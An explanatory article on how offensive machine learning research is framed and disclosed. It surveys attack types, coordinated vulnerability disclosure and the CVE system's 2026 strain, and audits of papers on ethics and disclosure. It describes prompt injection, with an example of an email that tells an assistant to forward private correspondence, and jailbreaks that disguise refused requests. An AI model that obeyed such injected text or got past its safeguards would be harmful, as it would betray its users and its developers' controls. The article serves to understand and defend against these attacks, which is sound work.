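# How offensive machine learning research is framed, disclosed and received

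## What is offensive machine learning research?

Offensive machine learning research is research whose main contribution is an attack on a machine learning system. Examples include making an image classifier mislabel a photograph, copying a company's model by sending it enough questions, and getting a chatbot to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Such work is dual-use because the same paper can help a company repair its product and help a criminal abuse it. Much of the debate over how researchers should publish attacks, and whom they should warn beforehand, stems from this dual use.

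Most of this work belongs to adversarial machine learning, a field that covers defences as well as attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the field as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so an attacker can tamper with those examples, or look for inputs on which the learned behaviour goes wrong, without finding any mistake in the code.

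### Attacks on machine learning and attacks with it

In this literature, "offensive" also describes machine learning that helps people attack other things, such as computer networks. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024) covers both uses under the headings "Offensive Against AI" and "Offensive Using AI", and *Graph of Effort* (2025) makes the same distinction. Usage is not settled, though. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) write about attacks on machine learning, but they use "offensive ML" only for machine learning as a weapon, such as deepfakes, and leave that subject out.

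Attacks with machine learning are older than today's language models. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes a survey by Mirsky and colleagues, first released in 2021, that listed 33 ways AI could help an attacker. The experts they asked worried most about impersonation, and Mirsky and colleagues judged AI too immature to carry out attacks without human supervision. That judgement was out of date by January 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described AI systems that had found and exploited vulnerabilities in real open-source projects on their own. The report also noted that AI had helped find and fix a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

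This second kind of work is relevant here because it involves similar decisions about release. Anyone who builds an AI agent that can break into software must decide who may have it and whom to tell about the vulnerabilities it finds. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders should build such agents themselves, just as security professionals have long attacked their own systems to test them. It also argues that most AI developers have been wrong to avoid offensive work.

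### Six kinds of attack, and who could repair the weakness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly identifies a panda in a picture but gives a different answer for a copy that looks the same to people. Researchers have also caused errors with stickers on road signs and, in face recognition, with printed spectacle frames. Developers can make a model less vulnerable by training it on altered inputs with their correct labels, but this takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. No known defence fully solves the problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe many defences that later attacks defeated, including 13 that Tramèr and colleagues got around in one study.

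Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that kept learning from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. The operator of such a system can filter what it learns from or stop the learning. For models trained on web data, the dataset host can also help prevent poisoning. Many large datasets are only lists of links, and the linked pages can change after the host compiles the list. The host can publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the original files, so that developers can check their downloads against them. If poisoned data still gets through, the developer has to find it in an enormous collection and usually has to retrain the model.

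In model extraction, the attacker copies a model, or learns its hidden parameters, by querying it. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of parameters, up to certain symmetries, from commercial language models they could only query. The company serving the model can limit the number of queries or return less detail with each answer, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get past such limits.

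An attacker may also want the model's training data. Researchers have recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles from language models by giving them a single sentence to continue. The developer is the one who can reduce this risk, preferably before training, by removing sensitive material or using differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. After training, the sure remedy is to retrain the model without the sensitive record. Techniques for making a model "unlearn" a record without full retraining give weaker guarantees.

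Prompt injection is text placed in material that a language model reads, which the model follows as if its user or operator had written it. For example, if a person asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email and one message contains an instruction to forward private correspondence to a stranger, the assistant may follow that instruction, because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, and use "direct" for instructions that the user types in. The model developer can train the model to prioritise instructions from some sources over others, and the application maker can restrict what the assistant may read and do. Neither measure gives full protection, so a sensible application maker assumes that some injections will succeed.

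A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to produce output that its developer used training or filters to prevent. A chatbot that refuses a plainly worded request may grant the same request if it is disguised. The developer can retrain the model, add a filter or suspend the user's account, but only while it controls the running copy. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, further training can remove the refusals entirely, and the developer cannot repair copies already in use.

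A weakness in generative AI may concern several organisations, because one company may train a model, another host it and a third build a product on it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could recur in dozens of products and services built on the same technology. The makers of those products could contain the flaw but not remove it, so a researcher who reports it only to the maker of the product where it was found may not reach the company that can fix it.

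### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

In security research, a threat model is a statement of the assumptions under which an attack succeeds or fails. Apruzzese and colleagues describe it in terms of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. A spammer's goal, for example, is to get advertisements into inboxes. The spammer knows roughly how spam filters work but has never seen the one protecting those inboxes, and can write any message but can't change the filter. One strategy is to misspell the words most likely to identify the message as spam, which spammers did long before academics studied it.

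An attacker's goals usually fall into the same categories as in the rest of computer security. The attacker may want to make the model produce wrong outputs (a breach of integrity), stop the system from serving its users (availability) or learn secrets about the model and its data (privacy). For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker wants the model to do its ordinary work for a forbidden purpose. Attackers' capabilities also vary widely. Some can alter training data or source code, while others can only send queries.

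Researchers have treated the attacker's knowledge most formally. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) write it as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features the model uses, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four carries out a "white-box" attack. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption lets researchers measure the worst case. In a "black-box" attack the attacker can only query the model, and many papers describe this as having no knowledge. Biggio and Roli object that an attacker always knows something. For example, a person attacking an animal classifier knows that its developer trained it on pictures of animals. They therefore put a hat on every symbol in the black-box case to show that it is the attacker's estimate.

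These assumptions affect disclosure. When researchers carry out a black-box attack on a commercial service, the obvious party to notify is the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the affected product. It may be hard to say who should hear first about a white-box attack on a network that the researchers trained for the purpose, because the attack doesn't target a particular product.

### A model is one part of a system

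An attack that defeats a machine learning model may not defeat the product that contains it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the model as one component of a larger system, in which other software prepares the model's input and more software, or a person, decides what to do with its output. In a network intrusion detection system, traffic that matches a known attack may take a separate path and never reach the model. They use Facebook's spam defences as a case study to criticise papers that assume a single classifier whose decision the attacker can see immediately. The sender of a blocked post may learn of the decision late, or never find out what triggered it.

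A system can also fail while its model is sound. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) concerns vulnerabilities in the software people use to load models trained by others. The researchers could report these to the software's maintainers and work out repairs with them, as with any other program. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform around a model to conventional cybersecurity for much the same reason. A maintainer can rewrite the particular lines that cause a fault in loading code, whereas a tendency to misread altered photographs is spread through everything the model has learned.

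### From spam filters to agents

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words in a spam email could get it past a simple filter while keeping it readable. Vassilev and colleagues identify 1988 work by Kearns and Li as a theoretical forerunner. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning was fit for use against adversaries, and divided attacks into those on training and those on the trained model. Researchers demonstrated poisoning attacks on computer worm detectors in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. Much of this early research concerned security tools, which already faced real attackers.

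Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the subject popular with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which did not involve an attacker. They were trying to understand how deep networks represent images. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r for which the classifier f gives f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still in its permitted range. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". They were puzzled that a network could do so well on new images but fail on near-copies of images it had classified correctly.

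Szegedy and colleagues also found that attacks can transfer between models. This has mattered a good deal for security, because an attack that a researcher develops on a private model may work on a product the researcher has never touched. They trained networks on separate halves of a collection of handwritten digits, altered images to fool a network trained on one half, and showed them to a network trained on the other. With the alterations enlarged to a set strength, the second network got 43% of the images wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of equal strength. Some attacks on language models transfer too. Inputs found with the help of open-weight models have worked against closed commercial ones.

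Biggio and colleagues had independently found a similar method in 2013, and malicious software was among their concerns. But the subject became popular only after Szegedy's paper. By 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on it in two years, and they complained that many newcomers thought the field began in 2014 and rediscovered what was already known. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 references on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024.

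The targets had also changed by then. Companies had put language models into search engines, programming tools and chatbots with millions of users, and had begun to build agents, programs that let a model take actions such as browsing the web or running code. An attack could now send out a user's files instead of only producing a wrong label. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still described research on agent security as being at an early stage.

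### Two research traditions and three choices

People came to this work from machine learning and computer security, which have different publishing norms. Machine learning researchers commonly post a preprint as soon as it is ready and link to their code. Security researchers generally warn the vendor privately and publish later, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They also have a settled argument for publishing attacks, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) summarises: attack papers help people find and fix bugs, show where research should go next and establish exactly what a system guarantees. In return, the security community expects the paper to offer insight or mitigations along with the attack.

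In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) studied research on the security of language technology and concluded that the NLP and security communities had formed their ethical norms in "separate silos". They point out that posting a preprint is itself a public disclosure. Researchers who follow machine learning's custom of posting preprints may therefore make a vulnerability public before considering whether to tell the vendor.

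Ideas have still passed between the two communities. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, trace how AI researchers adopted the vocabulary of software security in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also drew on software security. One of two master's students who published a replica of the model objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against adopting the field's conclusions along with its vocabulary, since publishing a software flaw does good largely because someone can patch it.

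Researchers who publish an attack have no single custom to follow, so they have to choose how to justify it, whom to tell, and what to release. The justification depends on the threat model, because claiming that an attack endangers people who use a product today is different from claiming that it shows something new about how networks learn. Whom to tell depends on who could fix the weakness, which is several companies for some attacks and nobody for others. Shevlane and Dafoe list the options for release, from basic results through detailed results, code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. Each step makes the attack easier for less skilled people to repeat. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* shared its complete preprint with every affected vendor, and withheld details that could help an attacker until a date agreed with the maintainers.

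## How does coordinated vulnerability disclosure work for ordinary software?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) usually involves four roles. A finder discovers the vulnerability. The vendor is normally the one who can fix it. A coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, can step in when a vendor doesn't answer or when many vendors use the same faulty code. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) gives the vulnerability a public identifier under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program. One organisation can fill several of these roles. For example, the open-source project curl is both the vendor and the CNA for its own software, which transfers data over the internet.

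### One report, from discovery to installation

OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a vulnerability in curl, published in June 2026, that could leak a password. Users can store login details in a file called .netrc. If someone gave curl a web address containing a username but no password, and the file had no entry for that username, curl could use another user's password for the same site.

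Coordinated disclosure starts when someone notices software behaving wrongly and works out what triggers it. The finder then writes privately to the project's security team, with steps for reproducing the fault. The team tries to reproduce it and decides whether it is a security problem or an ordinary bug.

Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, how the team fixes a flaw depends on its severity. The team fixes high and critical flaws in a private copy of the code that only it and the reporter can see, and considers an early release if the next planned one is too far off. It fixes low and medium flaws through the normal public process, so an observant outsider might notice the fix before the announcement. Meanwhile, the team obtains a CVE identifier and drafts an advisory that explains the problem, its impact, the affected versions and any workaround. After the release, the team publishes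 the advisory and, according to Stenberg, curl's lead developer, alerts the project's mailing lists and a wider list for open-source security.

The embargo is the period between the private report and publication. The CERT Coordination Center's policy is to publish 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists, with exceptions for unusual cases. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor issues a patch in that time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before releasing technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. When attackers are already using a flaw, the team allows only seven days for a patch.

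After publication, anyone who still runs the old version remains vulnerable. Many people get curl through a Linux distribution such as Debian, whose maintainers have to prepare their own packages. In September 2026, Debian's tracking page for a different curl flaw, *CVE-2026-18924*, listed fixed packages in the development branches but vulnerable ones in two established releases. Users of those releases could read about the flaw before they could install Debian's fix.

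### The quarrel over secrecy

This procedure grew out of a dispute over whether to publish vulnerabilities. In the early 1990s, a vendor that received a private report could leave the flaw unrepaired for months while customers knew nothing about it, and the finder could do little to change that. Advocates of full disclosure responded by publishing the details immediately, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. This warned customers and put pressure on vendors, but it also told attackers about unpatched flaws.

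In 2000 the security researcher Jeff Forristal, then known only as Rain Forest Puppy, drafted a compromise called RFPolicy. Under the policy, according to Dark Reading, whoever found a flaw would first give the vendor a chance to fix it, but could still publish alone if the vendor stopped sending updates or took unreasonably long over a patch. Many people came to call such arrangements "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. In 2010 Microsoft proposed the more neutral word "coordinated".

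### Does disclosure make vendors patch faster?

The compromise relies on vendors caring about publicity. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor will release a patch at a given moment if it hasn't already. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half.

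An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), put the increase at 137%. By that estimate, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day would have a chance of about 2.4% once the flaw became public. The 2006 version also estimated that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. In both versions, vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower when the CERT Coordination Center wasn't involved, so a coordinator may also speed up patching.

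It is hard to compare how quickly vendors patch publicly disclosed and privately reported flaws, because finders don't choose at random which flaws to make public. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, a 2016 post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyses data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team released. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The blogger suggests that finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, and that vendors fix the worst flaws first.

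To adjust for this, the blogger fitted a Cox model, a common type of hazard model, with severity, year and type of vendor as variables. The blogger concludes that patches take 35% longer after private disclosure, or 63% longer in a revised model. The 35% figure appears to have the wrong direction, because a positive coefficient in a Cox model of time to a patch means that patches arrive sooner, and the blogger's averaged coefficient for private disclosure is positive. At average severity, the published coefficients imply faster patches after private disclosure in 2001 and 2002, and after public disclosure in 2003. The model also fits poorly, with an R² of 0.148. It is too weak to overturn the result of Arora and colleagues, but it doesn't support that result either.

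Immediate publication may not be the best policy, even if disclosure speeds up patches. Arora and colleagues measured how quickly vendors responded, but attackers could still reach some customers before a faster patch does. Vendors may also have changed since the early 2000s. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites a large study which found that, from 2008, vendors fixed 80% of vulnerabilities before disclosure.

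Open-source maintainers don't always deal with a vulnerability before it is publicly disclosed. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) reviews earlier research, including an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports about Python packages. Maintainers dealt with about 41% of those vulnerabilities only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months. In another analysis, of 3,094 vulnerabilities, about a quarter still had no patch 30 days after disclosure.

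Outsiders can rarely tell how long a vendor knew about a flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) draws on public records for 3,756 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. None of those records gave the date someone reported the flaw to the vendor, so researchers can't use them to check whether vendors now respond faster than they did in Arora's data.

### Identifiers, weakness types and severity scores

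A CVE identifier is only a name that lets a vendor, a Linux distribution and a hospital's IT department be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the underlying kind of mistake. The password leak in curl, CVE-2026-8926, belongs to CWE-522, "Insufficiently Protected Credentials", along with similar mistakes in many other products.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The score depends partly on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much damage an attack could do. The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether a particular organisation is exposed to it.

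NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes in a new CVE record within about an hour, according to Poireault (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. Analysts then add details to it, such as a severity score and the affected versions, which help security teams decide what to patch first.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition adds that a vulnerability makes it possible to break a security policy, whether that policy is stated or only implied. Under the rules, CNAs should not treat a fault with no security impact as a vulnerability.

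The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it passes the case to another suitable CNA or to a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that others don't cover. CNAs count flaws separately if a vendor could fix them independently, so products with the same vulnerable code share one identifier. The CVE Program doesn't impose an embargo or any other disclosure policy, and CNAs should assign identifiers even when there is no fix.

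A vendor that is also a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) understands its own products, but it has to decide whether its own mistakes should get CVE identifiers. Stenberg argues in *a CVE dispute* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that every CVE for curl creates work for security teams around the world, and that curl should avoid raising alarms over purely theoretical problems. A finder may disagree with the project about which problems are purely theoretical. In February 2026, curl received its first formal dispute as a CNA, from someone who thought it should have assigned an identifier to a problem reported two months earlier.

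### The strain of 2026

The system was already struggling with volume when AI tools became good at finding bugs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 new CVEs for 2025. By mid-April 2026, the year's count had reached 18,247, nearly 28% more than in the same period a year earlier. The analyst Jerry Gamblin forecast about 70,000 for the full year. The article appeared days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in testing.

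On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to enrich every record in the NVD because it couldn't keep up with submissions, which had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog dating from early 2024.

According to AlgeriaTech, NIST now prioritises vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that counts as critical under a US executive order. MeriTalk also reports the two software categories. Other records still appear in the database, marked "Lowest Priority", and users can ask NIST to enrich them. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. In August it asked the public how to modernise the database, including how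 to use AI.

Some of the new records described bugs that didn't exist. In late July 2026 a batch of CVEs appeared for the database program SQLite, several with high or critical severity scores. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports on six that researchers at the security company JFrog checked. They compared the claims with SQLite's source code and ran the supposed demonstrations on the versions named, but none triggered the claimed fault. One advisory located the fault in a function that wasn't in the version it named, and another cited line numbers beyond the end of the file. Of 55 advisories from the same GitHub account, covering SQLite and other software, Berger judged 54 to be fabrications, probably AI-written, while the other contained a real bug.

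MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program, had assigned these identifiers itself. Hipp (2026), who leads SQLite's developers, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, pointed out that most CNAs handling other people's code trust requesters to have checked their claims. These CNAs often lack the money or software to check for themselves. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, within days of publication, but security teams had already spent time investigating.

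The current rules might not have prevented this. A CNA considering an identifier for someone else's product should make a reasonable effort to notify the vendor, but a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, may skip that step to save resources if the vendor isn't a CNA. SQLite could control its own identifiers by becoming a CNA, but when a forum user suggested this, Hipp replied, "I think I have enough process in my life already". SQLite warns readers that outsiders often file CVEs about its code without asking the developers, and that the records often contain mistakes.

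On 30 July, the CVE Program held an online forum on the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries had registered. The CVE Program (2026) summarised survey answers in which some participants described at least ten times as many reports as before, and many complained of duplicates and false alarms. Some said that obviously bad AI reports were becoming rarer, but that well-written ones could still be wrong and took a long time to check. AI also helped with the extra work. Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed had needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them.

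In his talk, "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Gamblin argued against alarm because more CVEs can mean that more organisations are looking for flaws and recording them, and only a small fraction need urgent action. This is a fair objection to treating the CVE count as a measure of danger, but it is less helpful to a volunteer maintainer, who has to read a report before knowing whether it matters. The forum ended without clear agreement on how far to change the program.

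The extra load overwhelming the disclosure system comes mainly from people using AI to find bugs in ordinary software or to report bugs that don't exist, rather than from weaknesses in AI models. Some survey respondents did mention risks from AI products themselves, such as prompt attacks.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to vulnerabilities their models find in other organisations' software, for an initial six months. The companies would have to supply reproducible evidence, have people validate each finding, notify the vendor before publication and, where feasible, propose a fix unless the maintainer doesn't want one.

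A participating company must not assign an identifier if the vendor is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). If the vendor isn't one, the company must offer it the choice of another CNA, and may assign the identifier and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. The terms require a documented coordinated disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws but don't set a minimum embargo. The time a small project gets to prepare a fix may therefore depend on each AI company's policy.

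### Five assumptions behind the procedure

CVD assumes that the finder can identify a vendor, which isn't always possible even with ordinary software. At the July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the CVE Program, described AI tools finding vulnerabilities in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign an identifier.

Coordinated disclosure also depends on the product having versions. Users can follow an advisory to replace one release with another only if they can tell the releases apart. Under the CVE rules, every record must identify at least one affected product, with details such as its name, version or date, and should also list the fixed versions.

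The vendor has to be able to reproduce the fault from the finder's steps, both to confirm it and to check that the repair worked. JFrog's researchers could test the SQLite claims because they could get the exact versions named and run the supposed demonstrations on them.

An embargo also makes sense only if someone can produce a fix. If nobody can, a 90-day embargo leaves users no safer and delays warning them.

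Finally, users must be able to install the fix. The operator of a web service can update it for all customers at once, but the owner of an old router may have to find and install the update themselves. Some products no longer receive updates. CNAs should still assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in these products, and must tag a record "unsupported-when-assigned" if it covers only unsupported products. Owners can then learn of the danger, although they may have to disconnect or replace the product.

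## What do audits of published papers show about ethics statements, disclosure and code?

Reporting a flaw in ordinary software usually produces advisories, release notes and CVE records. Attacks on machine learning models produce fewer such records, so much of the evidence about how researchers handle them comes from audits of published papers. An auditor collects papers on a subject and counts how many discuss ethics, mention warning the vendor or link to code.

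In one audit, none of 80 papers on the security of language technology declared a coordinated disclosure, though many of them attacked models with no obvious vendor to warn. Another audit found nine papers that described getting round a language model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned telling the company that made the model.

### Which papers the auditors read, and how

For the oldest of these audits, Apruzzese and colleagues started with the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security) published from 2019 to 2021. They picked 131 candidates based on session headings, titles and abstracts, then dropped 43, including papers on federated learning, in which many devices train a model together, and papers that proposed no attack or defence of their own. Two team members separately read each of the remaining 88 papers and answered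 12 questions about it, then met to compare answers.

All 88 papers predate ChatGPT. Of these, 72% focused on attacks and the rest on defences, and 63% ran their experiments on images. None of the 12 questions concerned ethics or disclosure, so this audit is useful here for its figures on code and what researchers attacked.

Lent and colleagues did examine ethics and disclosure. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They kept 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They estimate that the sample covers at least 35% of the security papers at the main conferences in their field.

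To find a discussion of ethics in each paper, the auditors looked first for an ethics section, then in the places where authors usually reflect on their work, such as the conclusion and limitations, and finally searched the text for "ethic". For disclosure, they read the same parts and the footnotes, then searched for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". They marked a paper "no" only if none of these steps found anything.

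The third audit concerns offensive machine learning research in its second sense, where machine learning is used to attack other systems. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Each paper introduced an agent in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a break-in, as a penetration tester would. Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through Scopus, a database of published research, and the other 19, mostly preprints, among works that cite two early papers in the field. They left out benchmarks and programs that only write exploits.

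Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven points. They took the points from the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. One researcher coded the papers and discussed hard cases with the other. Two language models then coded everything again as a check, and both researchers reviewed any disagreement. Five of the 54 papers are partly their own work.

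Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, covered far more papers but asked narrower questions. They examined 744 papers published from 2013 to 2022 at the same four conferences that Apruzzese's team used. They included any paper that used machine learning in its design, so the sample contains malware detectors and password-guessing tools as well as attacks on models. They checked whether the code was public and then tried to run it.

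| Audit | Papers | Discussed ethics | Reported telling a vendor | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and colleagues | 88 on attacks on machine learning and defences, 2019–2021 | Not counted | Not counted | 51% |
| Lent and colleagues | 80 on the security of language processing, 2019–2024 | 39 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 64% |
| Happe and Cito | 54 on autonomous hacking agents, 2023–2026 | 37 of 54 | 1 of 1 with a new software vulnerability; 0 of 9 with a safeguard bypass | 39%, and a further 11% printed prompts only |
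| Olszewski and colleagues | 744 using machine learning, 2013–2022 | Not counted | Not counted | 40% |

The samples overlap in time but differ in subject, and the auditors looked for code in different ways, so the last column is not evidence of a trend.

### What authors wrote about harm

Of the 80 papers on language processing, 41 did not discuss ethics. About 37% of the papers mentioned possible misuse. This was most common in work on backdoors, a kind of data poisoning that plants a hidden trigger in a model, and least common in work on adversarial examples. Some authors, more often those proposing defences, wrote that their work carried no risk. But one team warned that attackers could study its defence to get round it.

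Papers on hacking agents discussed ethics more often than language research papers did. Twenty had a titled ethics section and another 17 discussed ethics elsewhere in the text. The hacking papers are more recent on average, and it may be harder to describe a program that breaks into computers without mentioning criminal use. The difference therefore doesn't show that people who build hacking agents are more careful than language researchers.

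All 54 papers named someone who would benefit. In 39 (72%), the benefit was easing a shortage of penetration testers or providing security testing that more people could afford or use. In eight (15%), it was preparing defenders for attackers with similar tools. Only 24 papers described both good and bad consequences, and only four of those explicitly weighed the two and explained the decision to go ahead. Nine papers considered how better language models would affect their agent, but only two of these added that abuse would also become easier.

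Happe and Cito's main finding is that authors acknowledged dual use in 31 papers (57%) but reported a concrete mitigation in only eight (15%). They counted a mitigation as concrete if it involved disclosing a vulnerability or a safeguard bypass, withholding the code or restricting access to it for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to attackers who use language models. Laboratory precautions, such as running the agent in an isolated network, appeared in 91% of papers but didn't count. These precautions protect the experiment but have no effect once someone else has the agent.

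The size of the gap depends heavily on these definitions. If general advice to defenders, such as hardening a server, counts as mitigation, 17 papers offered it and the ratio falls to about two to one. Happe and Cito also calculated the most charitable ratio. They counted every unexplained failure to release code as a precaution, and every laboratory safeguard as a sign that the authors had understood the danger. That gave 52 papers that recognized the danger and 38 with mitigation, or 1.37 to one.

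A ratio of two totals also doesn't show what individual papers did. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use, seven reported a concrete mitigation and nine gave only general advice. The other 15 described a danger but offered no mitigation or advice. That 15 is probably the most useful figure in the audit, because it compares warnings and responses within the same papers and counts even general advice as a response.

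Ethics discussions across computer security have a similar weakness. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. Authors who discussed ethics concentrated on ethics board approval, protection of human participants and responsible disclosure, and seldom weighed harms against benefits. Researchers who attack machine learning may therefore be following the habits of the wider field when they omit this comparison.

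A rough check using the hacking-agent papers doesn't support Lent and colleagues' fear that papers outside reputable, peer-reviewed venues might be much worse than the ones they read. The 19 papers from the citation search were about one and a half times as likely to discuss ethics, consequences and dual use as the 35 from Scopus. They also included the only disclosed software vulnerability and all the restricted releases. However, they were more likely to release code or prompts (68% against 40%). With so few papers, none of these differences is statistically significant.

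### How many papers had someone to warn?

Lent and colleagues' count of zero reported disclosures should be measured against fewer than 80 papers, because researchers can report a disclosure only if they had something to disclose and someone to disclose it to. Some of the papers proposed defences. Many others attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or BERT and RoBERTa, older language models from Google and Meta that anyone can download.

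Lent and colleagues argue that BERT and RoBERTa are still candidates for disclosure because many people use them and the companies still distribute official versions. A warning could have helped, since Google could have put a notice beside the download, and companies with BERT in their products might have seen it. But the models are open-weight, so there would have been no patch to wait for during an embargo. Simply publishing the result would have given BERT's users much the same warning.

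The most informative cases are the papers that attacked commercial models, because a company could have changed those models. Lent and colleagues found no clear statement about disclosure in these papers either. They don't say how many such papers there were, and readers can't work it out from their chart of attacked models because one category combines GPT-3.5, which OpenAI controlled, with GPT-2 and GPT-J, which anyone can download. The number is below 80 and could be quite small.

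Their selection method may have reduced it further. They didn't search for "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", although those attacks often target a company's chatbot. They also left out preprints, though they note that many attack papers appear as preprints. They point to model extraction work outside their sample by Carlini and colleagues, who told OpenAI what they had found and published after the company responded. The audit is therefore good evidence about papers in the ACL Anthology but much weaker evidence about research on commercial chatbots.

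A disclosure rate for the older security papers would be misleading if the denominator included papers with no vendor to warn. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues read, only 20%, or about 18, experimented on a real system. They counted very popular public models as real, such as the object detector YOLO, so probably even fewer papers had a vendor able to issue a fix. Even if every researcher with a vendor to warn had disclosed, an auditor who divided the number of disclosures by 88 would have reported a rate of 20% at most, and might have concluded that four in five researchers were careless.

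Only one of the 54 hacking-agent papers reported a new vulnerability in ordinary software, and its authors disclosed it. The disclosure rate is therefore 2% of all the papers, or 100% of those with a vulnerability to disclose, but one case is too few for either percentage to describe the field. Most of the other papers automated known attacks, so they gave vendors nothing new to fix.

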